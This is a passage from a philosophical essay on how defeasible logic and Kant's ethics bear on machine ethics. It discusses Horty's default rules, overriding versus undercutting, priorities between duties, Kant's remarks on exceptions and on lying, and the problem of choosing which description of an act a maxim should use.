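| Neither rule | None | Care | No |
| Promise only | Care | None | No |
| Care only | Promise | Care | Yes |
| Both rules | Both | None | No |

Only the scenario containing the care rule matches its own set of binding rules. Its conclusion is N, and ¬V follows because you can't do both, so you should stay.

In a review of *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) notes that the logic can be stated fairly simply if one postpones some technical complications. One arises from the definition of "defeated". Suppose a doctor has forbidden anyone to enter the sick person's room, and a third rule with the highest priority requires you to obey the doctor. This rule defeats the care rule, so you should not nurse the patient. But the care rule is still triggered and still outranks the promise rule, so by the definition above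 it still defeats the promise rule. You end up with no duty to nurse or to visit, although you would expect the promise to bind again. To get the expected answer, you have to refine the definition so that a defeated rule cannot defeat another, or treat the doctor's order as cancelling the care rule rather than outranking it.

### Overriding and undercutting

A stronger opposing reason can override a duty, or something can undercut the duty by removing its force. The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction for beliefs. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If a reliable friend says it is white, you have a reason to believe that it is not red, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If you instead learn that a red light is shining on the wall, its looking red is no longer much evidence that it is red, though you have no reason to think it is another colour.

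Hart's case is an example of overriding. The promise is a genuine reason to visit, but the other person's illness is a stronger reason to stay. For an example of undercutting, suppose a man says he is collecting money for a hospital, you promise him some, and you then learn that he invented the hospital. You are free of the promise even if you have no competing use for the money. A Kantian can explain this by saying that a promise binds because you chose to commit yourself, and the man's deception kept you from knowing what you were choosing.

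A priority ordering cannot represent the fraud, because learning of it gives you no duty to keep your money. You may still decide to give it to him. Horty handles such cases by letting a rule's conclusion exclude another rule. Let Q mean that you promised the money, M that you pay it, and F that the man obtained the promise by fraud:

- **Payment rule:** Q → M.
- **Fraud rule:** F → Out(payment rule), where "Out" means that the payment rule no longer counts as triggered.

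If W = {Q, F}, the only acceptable scenario contains the fraud rule alone, because the fraud rule excludes the payment rule. Neither M nor ¬M follows. In Hart's case, by contrast, ¬V follows because you have a positive duty to do something incompatible with visiting.

The two kinds of defeat also differ in what would restore the duty. If someone else arrives to nurse the sick person, the promise to visit binds again, but no change in your other obligations could make the promise to the swindler binding. An exclusion can itself be defeated, however. If you learn about the fraud and then promise the man the money anyway, you have made a new promise, which the old deception doesn't invalidate.

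A scholar quoted by UC Davis cites promises made under duress as a common objection to a Kantian rule against breaking promises. Undercutting can answer this objection without ranking any other duty above promise-keeping. Hart made a similar point about law in his 1949 paper, describing conditions that can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the agreement meets the standard definition of one. A defender of the specification approach could instead define "promise" to exclude fraud and duress, but would then need a complete list of what makes a promise void.

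Considerations can also strengthen, weaken or reverse a reason. *The Shape of Ethics* (Barrish, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that tries to reconcile Kant with moral particularism, gives the example of a promise that counts for more because you made it to a friend. Particularism is the view that moral judgement does not depend on principles. Jonathan Dancy, who defends it, argues that giving pleasure usually counts in favour of an act but counts against it when the pleasure is a sadist's. Defeasible logic can represent this with one rule that excludes the usual reason and another that counts sadistic pleasure as a reason against the act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the logic therefore leaves a place for general rules even if Dancy is right about how reasons work.

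### What to do when no priority is known

Suppose you have promised to spend the same evening with Anna and with Ben, who live in different towns. Neither promise has priority, so there are two acceptable scenarios, one in which you visit Anna and one in which you visit Ben. Cautious reasoning, often called sceptical, accepts only what follows in every acceptable scenario. Bold reasoning, often called credulous, picks one scenario and accepts what follows in it.

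A cautious reasoner concludes that you should visit Anna or Ben. If both visits require a train journey, you should also go to the station. These conclusions rule out staying at home but don't tell you which train to take. A bold reasoner picks one person, such as Anna, and concludes that you should visit her. Another bold reasoner could pick Ben with equal justification.

On another version of bold reasoning, you have a duty if it follows in at least one acceptable scenario. So you have a duty to visit Anna and a duty to visit Ben, but no duty to visit both, because no scenario contains both visits. This describes your predicament more fully than picking one scenario would, but gives you less guidance. Horty's book develops two logics of obligation, one on which such conflicts remain and one on which you have only a duty to visit one or the other.

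Whether a machine can safely pick either of two duties depends on why neither has priority. If the promises to Anna and Ben really are equally important, picking one does no harm. But if a programmer forgot to rank care above promises, bold reasoning may lead a machine to leave a dying person in order to keep an appointment. Cautious reasoning would not recommend leaving, but it would not forbid it either, because it implies only that the machine should give care or keep the appointment. A cautious machine could at least report the tie to a person, if there is time.

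In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright draws on Kant's philosophy of law to argue that a logic for machines should expose conflicts between legal obligations so that people can resolve them by qualifying the laws. This favours the version of bold reasoning that keeps both duties in view.

### Powers's Kantian machine

Powers was one of the first to suggest nonmonotonic logic for a specifically Kantian machine. His paper came out in 2006 and reappeared in a collection as Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*. He asks what a computer would need in order to produce at least an imitation of ethical deliberation, and remarks that many humans may do no better. He considers three readings of Kant's categorical imperative, the basic moral principle of which the universal law test is one formulation:

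- **Mere consistency:** The machine deduces what it may do from the facts, by checking whether a maxim is consistent.
- **Commonsense practical reasoning:** The machine also uses everyday knowledge about how the world works, which calls for nonmonotonic logic.
- **Coherency:** The machine fits maxims together into a coherent system. Powers compares this to belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs when a new one contradicts it.

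In an earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) gave his reason for going beyond consistency. He warned that a simple consistency test might be vacuous because it would forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. He suggested adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules, and noted that reasoning with them might be nonmonotonic.

The loan maxim contains no formal contradiction by itself, so the machine also needs information about how lenders behave to derive one. A default rule can supply part of that information by letting the machine infer that a lender believes a promise to repay unless something indicates otherwise. When one person makes a false promise, the rule applies and the borrower gets the money. If everyone short of money promises falsely and lenders know this, their knowledge blocks the rule, so the machine can no longer infer that the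 lender believes the promise or that the borrower gets the loan.

The default rules here describe how people behave, whereas Ross's duties concern what people should do. The machine can therefore use default logic within the universal law test and still handle exceptions by rewriting maxims. In Singh's implementation of the specification approach, adding facts never removes a prohibition. Default logic would change this, because if the belief that a maxim defeats its own goal rests on a default rule, new information can remove both the belief and the prohibition.

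Powers did not work this out in detail. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) notes that he gave neither a formalization nor an implementation, and a survey, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), reports that nobody had implemented any of his three readings. The survey does describe a related project that used answer set programming, a nonmonotonic form of logic programming, to model Kant's imperative alongside Benjamin Constant's objection to it. Constant, a contemporary of Kant, argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, so we do not owe it to a murderer at the door.

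Part of the difficulty is computational. Before applying a default rule, a machine has to check that nothing it accepts contradicts the rule's justification. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no program can do this in every case, because a program that hasn't yet found a contradiction may still find one later. A practical system has to limit what its rules can express or how long it searches.

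### Where do the priorities come from?

A Kantian would presumably want to derive priorities from the universal law test. One could test two maxims for each kind of conflict, such as leaving a sick person in order to keep a promise, and breaking the promise in order to stay. If only one maxim passes, the duty it follows has priority. If both pass, neither duty has priority. If both fail, the test leaves the agent with no permissible option.

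In Hart's case, the test gives weak support to the ranking most people would choose, because it yields only an imperfect duty to help. A simpler rule that ranked all perfect duties above all imperfect ones would give the wrong answer, because the promise would then defeat the duty to help. Testing each conflict separately also means writing the conflict into the maxim's circumstances, so the priority would only record a result obtained by the specification approach.

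Ross relied instead on intuition, treating the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics. This explains how we could know that one duty outweighs another in a given case, but not why it does. Barrish cites the philosopher Robert Audi's worry that intuitionists have a list of duties but few principles for combining them. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, add that morally irrelevant features of a situation can influence people's intuitions. They also argue that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite examined whether ethicists live up to their beliefs rather than the quality of their intuitions.

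A machine might also learn priorities from cases. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built medical systems that do this, starting from Ross's idea of prima facie duties. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), they describe ethics as a field that requires study and experience, and urge AI researchers to respect ethicists' expertise, which their method uses as training data.

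Hooker and Kim explain it with a patient who doesn't want to take a medicine at the prescribed time. The medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable, and missing it would do no harm. Should the system notify the overseer? It scores each option by how far the option satisfies or violates three duties:

| Option | Avoiding harm | Providing benefit | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
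| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The Andersons take "don't notify" to be correct, drawing on work in medical ethics. They give the program such cases with the right answers marked, and it uses inductive logic programming to search for a general principle that fits them all. The resulting principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and would either involve any harm or severely reduce the benefit to the patient.

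Autonomy prevails if the decision is fully autonomous, or if no harm and only a small benefit is at stake. Otherwise it gives way, so autonomy has no fixed rank among the duties. The program starts with duties that can defeat each other and ends with a rule that includes these conditions.

Hooker and Kim object that the scores misrepresent autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand people by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. They argue that to forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. This is a good objection to adding up scores, but the learned principle doesn't do that. It never allows a challenge to a fully autonomous decision, however large the benefit. However, it covers only patients' decisions about their own care, so it cannot settle the manager's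 case.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the system has no agreed verdicts to learn from where ethicists disagree. The Andersons respond that machines should not make decisions in such cases, but Hooker and Kim point out that a machine may have to act, and that declining to choose is itself a choice. They propose testing whether an agent's reasons for acting are consistent with the assumption that everyone with those reasons acts the same way. This universalization test avoids numerical scores but, like the specification approach, puts the relevant conditions into the agent's plan of action.

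### Do priorities only record verdicts?

One objection to the defeat approach is that its priorities may only record verdicts reached by other means. In Hart's case, we ranked care above the promise because we already thought you should stay, so the logic returned the verdict we had put in. The Andersons' system explicitly starts from verdicts, since its training cases come with the answers. If so, the defeat approach explains how to organise moral judgements but not how to justify them. Furlan made much the same complaint about the specification approach.

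Horty's reply, in an article also called *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), is that the priorities can themselves be conclusions of default reasoning. Suppose leaving the sick person would do irreversible harm, but you could visit your friend another day. Call this fact H, and add a rule:

- **Irreversibility rule:** H → (promise < care).

The facts now trigger the irreversibility rule, which ranks care above promises, so nobody has to enter that ranking directly. The care rule then defeats the promise rule as before, and the only acceptable scenario contains the irreversibility rule and the care rule.

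Someone might answer with a rule that perfect duties take priority over imperfect ones, which implies that care < promise. The priority rules now conflict. If neither outranks the other, there are again two acceptable scenarios, one in which you stay and one in which you go. You then need a reason to prefer one priority rule to the other, and someone can question that reason too. The argument has to stop somewhere, so Horty's logic cannot supply the justification by itself, and neither can any other logic, including those used for the specification approach.

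Even so, a derived priority can do more than repeat the verdict that prompted it. The irreversibility rule also applies to unforeseen conflicts between promises and care. If you have promised to drive a friend to see her dying father for the last time she can, and a neighbour with a bad cold wants company, breaking the promise would do the irreversible harm. The rule therefore doesn't support putting care first, and anyone who still wants to do so needs another reason.

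## Which approach does Kant's own text support?

Kant's remarks on exceptions mostly favour the specification approach for the duty an agent ends up with. His remarks on the considerations that lead to that duty are closer to the defeat approach. He never set out a theory of exceptions, and the remarks come from four works published between 1785 and 1797, some about moral duties and others about the laws of a state. Scholars cite them by volume and page of the Prussian Academy's edition, so 6:224 means volume 6, page 224.

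### Conditions inside the law

The clearest support for built-in conditions comes from a long footnote at 8:347–348 in Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). The essay proposes six preliminary articles for peace between states, all of them prohibitions. Three, such as the ban on using assassins and poisoners in war, apply at once in all circumstances. The others allow delay. One of these forbids a state to acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. A state that has already done so must restore the other's freedom, but it may wait, though not indefinitely, if acting too hastily would defeat the purpose.

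Kant says that this latitude is not an exception to the legal rule. In the footnote, he complains that civil law usually handles permissions badly. Legislators state a prohibition on its own, then add that it does not apply in case 1, case 2, case 3 and so on indefinitely. They find these cases by "groping among cases that come up", in the translation quoted in *Kant on Permissive Law* (Brecher and Hirsch, 2025), or "probing among actual cases", in another. Kant wants permissions included in the formula of the prohibition itself, as conditions that limit it.

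Kant connects this complaint with a prize that Count Joseph Nikolas von Windischgrätz (1744–1802) had offered for showing how to draft property contracts so unambiguous that they would rule out any lawsuit. Kant regrets that people abandoned the problem so quickly. He thinks the possibility of such a formula, similar to a mathematical one, is the only real test of consistent legislation. Without it, we have only laws that hold for the most part (in German, *im Allgemeinen*), while the concept of law seems to require laws that hold in every case (*allgemein*).

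This is close to the specification approach, but Kant criticises adding a condition to a maxim whenever a hard case turns up. He wants a principle that supplies the conditions. His own example contains such a principle, since "restore the state's freedom as soon as haste would no longer defeat the purpose" covers situations nobody has foreseen. Officials still have to judge what counts as haste, so even this rule is far from a mathematical formula. Kant called Windischgrätz's problem unsolved.

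Scholars disagree about what a permissive law does. Reinhard Brandt thinks it provisionally permits something that remains prohibited. That would be closer to the defeat approach, because another rule would defeat the prohibition without removing it. Brecher and Hirsch reply that the prohibition and the permission belong to a single law, which would contradict itself if it forbade an act and also allowed people to violate the ban. On their reading, the act is genuinely permitted when the conditions hold. This fits the footnote better, because Kant wants the conditions included in the law itself.

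Kant's lectures give more support to general rules with exceptions. According to notes that Johann Friedrich Vigilantius took in 1793–94 (27:514), Kant distinguished universal prohibitions, which hold in all circumstances, from general ones, which hold in the great majority of cases but can have exceptions. A general prohibition closely resembles a default rule. Kant's example is the prohibition on letting might replace right, which has an exception when force is the only way to found a state. But by 1795 he was treating laws that hold only for the most part as second best.

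### Exceptions that Kant rejects

In a footnote to the *Groundwork* (4:421), Kant defines a perfect duty as one that "admits no exception in favor of inclination". This seems to imply that imperfect duties do admit such exceptions. Zimmermann (2023), in *Was versteht Kant unter einer „Ausnahme“?* ("What does Kant mean by an 'exception'?"), points out that for Kant all duties hold without exception, and argues that Kant uses the word "exception" in several senses. Kant also says in the *Groundwork* (4:408) that the moral law must hold with absolute necessity rather than "with exceptions".

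Kant does not say in the footnote at 4:421 what happens when the reason for the exception is another duty. If you stay with the sick person in Hart's case, you may be acting against your inclinations. So the footnote does not count against either approach. Kant also says that he is dividing duties this way only to arrange his examples, and he leaves the proper division to a later book.

At 4:424 he adds that a wrongdoer who exempts himself from a law turns the universality of the principle into mere generality, the contrast he later draws between kinds of law in *Toward Perpetual Peace*. A defender of general duties with exceptions therefore has to show that the exceptions are not made for the agent's convenience. But the specification approach is open to the same suspicion. At 4:405, Kant describes a human tendency to argue against strict laws of duty and make them fit our wishes better,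 and adding a convenient condition to a maxim is an easy way to do this.

Kant's strongest statement against exceptions is in his 1797 essay on a supposed right to lie, which replies to Constant's argument that abstract principles need intermediary principles to connect them with actual cases. Kant answers that intermediary principles may determine more closely how a principle of right applies, but may never contain exceptions to it, because exceptions would destroy the universality that makes it a principle (8:430). Richardson similarly denies that adding an exception to a norm counts as specifying it.

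Kant does not use this distinction to help the householder who is hiding a friend from a murderer. He stipulates that the householder has to answer yes or no, and he calls truthfulness in declarations an unconditional command of reason (8:427). He would therefore presumably regard Korsgaard's narrower maxim about the disguised murderer as a forbidden exception. He also does not let a duty to protect the friend outweigh the duty to be truthful, because on his view the friend has no claim that could compete with truthfulness. Kant distinguishes harming people from wronging them. A truthful answer may happen to harm the friend, but it does not wrong him, because nobody has a right to demand that someone else lie for his benefit.

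Many Kantians discount the essay. H. J. Paton blamed it on Kant's bad temper in old age. Wood (2011) finds Kant's views on truthfulness reasonable or at least defensible, but questions whether the murderer example fits the principles Kant applies to it. Wood has elsewhere called Kant's absolute statements about lying rhetorical exaggerations. Timmermann (2025), in the introduction to *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie*, replies that this would make Kant guilty of lying about lying.

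Kant argues in the essay that a right to lie would threaten the possibility of contracts. In *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025), Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750. The essay's strictness about lying is harder to dismiss than its argument, because Kant is just as strict in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he treats lying as a violation of a duty to oneself.

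Kant had been more lenient in his ethics lectures of the 1770s, where he accepted some untruthful statements in extreme cases and distinguished an untrue statement (*falsiloquium*) from a lie (*mendacium*). This in effect applies the specification approach to the definition of "lie". *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths* (Sánchez Polo, 2026), a review of Timmermann's book, explains that Kant had rejected the distinction by 1797. Anyone who cites Kant in support of a narrower rule about lying therefore relies on a position he gave up.

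### Grounds of obligation

The passage that best fits the defeat approach is at 6:224, in the introduction to *The Metaphysics of Morals*. The philosopher Gregory Salmieri quotes it in Mary Gregor's standard translation in Cato Unbound's *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (2016). The argument has these steps:

1. A duty expresses the practical necessity of an action.
2. Two opposed rules cannot both be necessary at the same time.
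3. So if it is a duty to act on one rule, acting on the opposite rule is contrary to duty.
4. So duties cannot collide.
5. However, a rule that an agent prescribes to himself may contain two grounds of obligation, one or the other of which is too weak to bind him.
6. When two such grounds conflict, the stronger ground prevails.

A ground of obligation is a consideration that can bind an agent but may be too weak to do so in a given case. Kant explicitly rejects the formula that the stronger obligation takes precedence. If one of two conflicting grounds is too weak to bind, it creates no obligation, so there is only one obligation in that case.

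On the defeat reading, your promise to your friend and the sick person's need are both grounds. Either alone would bind you, but the need is stronger, so you have a duty to stay. Line 6 then serves as Horty's priority ordering. Timmermann's *Kantian Dilemmas?* (2013) supports part of this reading. He describes grounds as defeasible and says they result from valid arguments that the agent correctly judges to apply in the situation. Mark D. White, whom Salmieri is answering, goes further and thinks the ground of an imperfect duty, such as saving an innocent life, can outweigh the ground of a perfect duty, such as not lying.

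This reading assumes that general duties such as "keep your promises" are only grounds, or reports of grounds, and that premise is not in the passage. If "keep your promises" is a duty in the sense of line 1, it is necessary and cannot be defeated. Timmermann also holds that conflicts between grounds arise only among ethical duties. Kant discusses contracts under the heading of right, so a duty of beneficence might not be able to defeat a contractual promise. One can therefore accept that grounds defeat each other and still think that Kant would have told you to keep the appointment.

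Salmieri thinks that in such conflicts the rule that gives way is only the agent's own policy. As a teenager, he resolved to take every opportunity to play the guitar in front of an audience. One night, when he was about to go on stage at a bar, the manager asked whether he was over 21. He wasn't. Kant recognises a duty to develop one's talents, but it doesn't require anyone to play the guitar, or to play on every occasion, so Salmieri's resolution had to give way to the duty not to lie. On his reading, perfect duties never give way, and all duties have the same ground, which is that one cannot will the contrary maxim as a universal law.

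The example fits the passage, but the claim about a single ground does not fit well. If every duty has the same ground, and a policy without that ground doesn't bind at all, it is hard to see why Kant would call one ground stronger than another. He also doesn't say at 6:224 that the ground of a perfect duty is always stronger.

### Was the final duty always specific?

Supporters of the specification approach can use the same passage. They start from line 4 and apply it to Hart's case:

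1. You have a duty to stay with the sick person.
2. Duties cannot collide, so you have no duty to visit your friend.
3. A duty to keep every promise would require you to visit.
4. So you have no duty to keep every promise.

They conclude that your real duty was always more specific, and never covered promises you could keep only by neglecting someone dangerously ill. *Can Kant tell us what to do?* (2023) similarly argues that a maxim can include the context in which it applies, and that if it is valid with that context, it binds without further qualification. Line 5 of Kant's argument also fits this view, because he places the competing grounds within a rule that the agent prescribes to himself.

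The four-step argument works if you grant its first step, but it shows only that a duty to keep every promise is too broad, not that there is a narrower rule with all its conditions written in. Kant would add that every duty rests on a universal law. But "in every case, act on the stronger ground" is also universal. It has no exceptions and lists no conditions, and someone who thinks general rules can be defeated can accept it.

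The ban on colliding duties doesn't rule out default logic either. If Oa means that you have a duty to do a, the ban is ¬(Oa ∧ O¬a), which is how Wright writes it when using the passage to design a logic for machines. Horty's treatment of Hart's case leaves you with only a duty to stay, so the final duties are consistent, as Kant requires. Only the version of bold reasoning that keeps both conflicting duties violates the ban. Kant doesn't say what happens when neither ground is stronger.

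*Can Kant tell us what to do?* objects that the whole framework of prima facie duties is "decidedly non-Kantian", because something is either practically necessary or not a duty. This is a fair objection to Ross's term, but most of it no longer applies if we speak of grounds of obligation instead. Kant also gives no way to measure a ground's strength, which is a more serious problem, and Timmermann concedes that it is difficult to say in theory what makes some grounds stronger than others. *Ein Konflikt in der Maxime* (2023) ("A Conflict in the Maxim") makes the solution depend partly on how conscientiously the agent judges, which does not give a programmer the priority ordering they need.

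### Being faithful to Kant and being useful

The passages establish that an agent's final duties never conflict, that a law in the strict sense has no exceptions, and that grounds of obligation can conflict before there is a final duty. They leave open whether familiar general duties are laws or only grounds. One could therefore combine the approaches without contradicting Kant, by allowing grounds to conflict and then stating the result as an exceptionless duty. Judging by 8:348, he would object to adding conditions or priorities one case at a time without a principle.

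Even a clear answer about Kant would not show which approach is better. Singh refines maxims, the form that Kant's remarks about law favour, yet concludes that you may lie to Bill. A machine that followed Kant's 1797 verdict would tell Bill that Sara is at home if it had to answer yes or no, and few people would want such a machine. Conversely, a programmer could store Kant's duties as default rules simply because such rules are easier to edit, and the machine could still reach Kant's verdicts.

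## How detailed should a maxim be?

In a footnote to the *Groundwork*, Kant defines a maxim as the subjective principle of willing. As *Maxims responsibility and causal laws* (2023) points out, he explains little more than that, and he gives no rule for how much of the situation a maxim should describe. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that his universal law test is "useless" unless something settles which descriptions of an action are relevant when one forms a maxim about it (quoted in Schumski's *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles*, 2017).

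### One act, three verdicts

Suppose a prison guard locks a man in a cell. A court has sentenced the man for theft, but he is innocent, and the guard doesn't know this. At least three principles cover what the guard does:

| Principle | Could one will it as a universal law? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| I lock people up when it serves my purposes. | No. Anyone might be the next victim. | Forbidden |
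| When a court has sentenced someone for theft, I lock them up to deter theft. | Yes. Theft becomes rarer, and honest people have little to fear. | Permitted |
| When a court has sentenced an innocent person for theft, I lock them up to deter theft. | No. Innocent people lose their freedom and nobody gains much. | Forbidden |

The example adapts Dancy's series of cases about causing pain, which he uses to argue that each new fact can reverse a moral verdict. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, connects these cases with Anscombe's objection.

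Under Singh's definitions, adding a circumstance to a maxim can never turn a pass into a fail. That result covers only whether the maxim's goal is achieved, so it doesn't apply to the verdicts here, which come from the fourth step of the test and depend on what one could rationally will. A person might accept a practice because its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, yet reject a part of it that has only drawbacks.

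O'Neill explains the difficulty in *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2014), a chapter of her book *Acting on Principle*, first published in 1975. A principle covers many acts and each act falls under many principles, so testing principles settles what to do only if all the principles covering an act pass or all fail. Otherwise we need a way to choose which principle to test.

### Maxims as general policies

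One way to choose is to require maxims to be general. Kant's examples include letting no insult pass unavenged and increasing one's wealth by every safe means. Otfried Höffe takes maxims to be general principles by which people lead whole areas of their lives. O'Neill moved in a similar direction in the 1980s, treating maxims as fundamental intentions that guide people in adopting more specific principles. Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, objects that intentions can be more or less general, so one still has to find the right level of generality.

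The guard's policy might be to do whatever his job requires. In *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, Hoesch and Sticker (2021) set out a dilemma for policies like this. If he means to do his job no matter what, he would also obey an order to starve the prisoners. Nobody could will that as a universal law, so the policy fails even on days when he locks up only the guilty. If he means to do his job as long as nothing else of moral importance is at stake, one could will the policy, but it doesn't apply when an innocent man's freedom is at stake. O'Neill's more specific principles might fill the gap, but Hoesch and Sticker point out that someone then has to evaluate those principles too.

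### Maxims as what the agent has in mind

O'Neill answered in 1975 that we should test the principle on which the agent actually acts or proposes to act. The guard thinks he is carrying out a just sentence, so his maxim is the second one in the table, which passes.

But the innocent man is still in the cell. O'Neill accepted this kind of result, writing that Kant's theory "tells us how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right". Timmons calls an act weakly subjectively right if the agent honestly believes it is right, and strongly subjectively right if that belief is also rational. If the guard ignored a letter proving the prisoner's alibi, his act might be weakly but not strongly right.

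O'Neill also advised agents to check their maxims for ignorance, bias and self-deception. Timmons replies that only some ignorance matters. The guard doesn't need to know what happens in his nerves when he turns the key, but he should look into the alibi. To tell which kinds of ignorance matter, he needs the account of relevance that O'Neill hoped to do without.

By 2018 O'Neill had rejected the problem altogether. She argued that someone deciding what to do has no particular act to describe, because the act doesn't exist yet, and that her critics were thinking like spectators. But an agent still has to describe the situation. As Vaccarino Bremner says, if you see something as bullying rather than teasing, you already have some idea of what to do about it.

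Even when we know what an agent is thinking, the wording of the maxim can change the verdict. Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues that Korsgaard's defence of lying to Bill, the murderer at the door, works only if your maxim is to lie to people you believe are murderers. Suppose your maxim is simply to lie to murderers, and everyone acts on it. Bill can then reason as follows:

1. Everyone lies when a murderer asks where his victim is.
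2. I am a murderer asking where my victim is.
3. So this person will lie to me.

Bill no longer believes the lie, so the maxim fails. If the maxim is instead about people you believe are murderers, Bill can't conclude that you are lying, because he thinks you take him for an ordinary caller.

Pruss thinks the version without "believe" is the real maxim, because it expresses what the agent cares about. Someone who wants to learn from the wise wants to learn from people who are wise, not from people she merely thinks are wise. This seems right about what people value, but the resulting universal law is strange, because people would lie even to murderers they had no reason to suspect. Pruss accepts this, arguing that Kant asks us to imagine a law of nature, which need not work through anyone's reasons. So two people could agree about everything you are thinking at the door and still disagree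 about whether the test permits the lie.

### Maxims that list every relevant feature

We could instead put every morally relevant feature into the maxim and nothing else. Derek Parfit (*On What Matters*, 2011) saw no difficulty in such maxims. The prisoner's innocence clearly matters, so we should test the third maxim in the table, which fails. That is the right verdict on the act, although few people would blame a guard who had no way of knowing that the prisoner was innocent.

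Someone still has to decide which features are relevant. Hoesch and Sticker suggest that a feature is relevant if it affects our reasons to will that something happen. Our reasons for wanting a person to receive a benefit might depend on how badly off she is, whether others need it more and whether she helped to produce it, but not on her sex or skin colour. Anyone applying the test therefore already has to know a good deal about what is worth wanting.

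Extra detail also makes it harder to derive positive duties. Samuel Kahn argues this in *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test to Derive Obligations*, using the example of a person who is deciding whether to help at a soup kitchen:

1. An option is obligatory only if it is the only permissible one.
2. If an act is permissible under one description, it is also permissible under some more specific description.
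3. So if it is permissible to help at local soup kitchens, it is also permissible to adopt the maxim of helping there at weekends, or when a friend can come too.
4. These are different maxims, so none of them is the only permissible option.
5. So none of them is obligatory.

Kahn concludes that if the universal law test is our only standard, we have no obligations. Leaving irrelevant features out of maxims would reduce the number of permissible options, since it presumably makes no moral difference whether a friend comes along. But Kahn also lists a maxim of helping when the kitchen is short of staff, and the shortage does matter because it affects how much good the help does. So more than one permissible option remains.

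### An egoist who pays his debts

Parfit preferred detailed maxims because of what he called the Mixed Maxims Objection. A mixed maxim is one on which a person can perform both wrong acts and innocent ones. His argument goes like this:

1. It is wrong to act on a maxim that one could not will as a universal law.
2. A policy, such as "do whatever would be best for me", is a maxim.
3. Nobody could rationally will that everyone act on this policy.
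4. An egoist acts on it when he cheats people, but also when he pays his debts or puts on warmer clothes.
5. So he acts wrongly when he pays his debts or puts on warmer clothes.
6. But that is absurd.

Parfit's solution is to give up line 2 and stop counting policies as maxims. In *Responses* (2017), he compares this to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew.

Some Kantians, including Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm, reply that Kant's formula applies to maxims rather than acts. The egoist's policy is wrong, but it doesn't follow that everything he does in following it is wrong. Hoesch and Sticker agree, but they see a worse problem underlying the original one, which is that if any maxim might be mixed, we may learn nothing from a verdict on a maxim about which acts are permissible.

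Parfit also considered the reply that what the egoist does is not wrong but "his doing of it" is, and thought this still absurd in the case of the warm clothes. Hoesch and Sticker disagree. Suppose the egoist is about to take some medicine for a cold when someone tells him that a dying person needs it. On his policy, he would take it anyway. So even when nobody else needs the medicine, his policy avoids harm only by luck. He could correct this without giving up self-interest, by adding the condition that he doesn't violate other people's rights. This is a convincing criticism of his character, but it is still implausible that he acts wrongly in putting on a jumper.

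Hoesch and Sticker judge acts by revising a proposal by Pogge and Nyholm, on which an act is permissible if one could perform it on at least one permissible maxim. The egoist may pay his debts, because an honest person could do the same on a permissible maxim. Since a person could tailor a maxim to excuse almost anything, Hoesch and Sticker require that a permissible maxim mention only morally relevant features. Unlike Parfit, they don't require it to mention every such feature, so a policy can still be a maxim. One of their examples is to keep promises even when doing so slightly disadvantages a third person, as long as nothing else is at stake.

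The guard's case is difficult for this proposal. The second maxim in the table mentions only relevant features and passes, so the proposal seems to permit the guard to lock up the man even if he knows the man is innocent. Hoesch and Sticker could answer that a maxim can fail because it leaves out something important. Their example is a man pointing a gun at you whose maxim is to move his finger if he is in the mood. Nobody could will that everyone act on that maxim, because we would all be in constant danger. But wrongful convictions are much rarer, and people who want protection from theft might accept the risk. If they could not rationally accept it, no prison system with fallible courts would pass the test. The verdict on the guard therefore depends on how much risk one can rationally will, which the proposal doesn't specify.

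In *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims*, Kahn (2020) argues that earlier replies to Parfit fail. His reply, which draws on *The Metaphysics of Morals*, uses the universal law test to determine the moral status of maxims, types of act and particular acts. Someone who distinguishes these three can condemn the egoist's policy and still approve of paying debts as a type of act, so line 5 of Parfit's argument no longer follows. But the guard's act belongs to several types at once, including carrying out a sentence and imprisoning an innocent man, and we still need to know which of them to consider.

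### Where relevance comes from

Timmons thinks that Kant's ethics contains an answer to Anscombe that most critics have missed. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, a method for working out what to do. The two can differ. A utilitarian's criterion is how much happiness an act produces, but people might produce more happiness overall by minding their own business than by trying to calculate it, in which case the best decision procedure for a utilitarian would be a selfish one.

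On Timmons's reading, the universal law test is Kant's decision procedure, and the requirement to treat humanity as an end in itself is his criterion of right and wrong. An act is right or wrong because of how it affects people as rational agents. If a maxim fails the test, that is a sign that the act is wrong, but not the reason it is wrong. The criterion also determines which features of an act belong in the maxim. Timmons finds a partial list of these features in the duties of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant discusses lying, servility, ingratitude and malice, among other things. Calling an act a lie, for example, already describes it in a morally relevant way.

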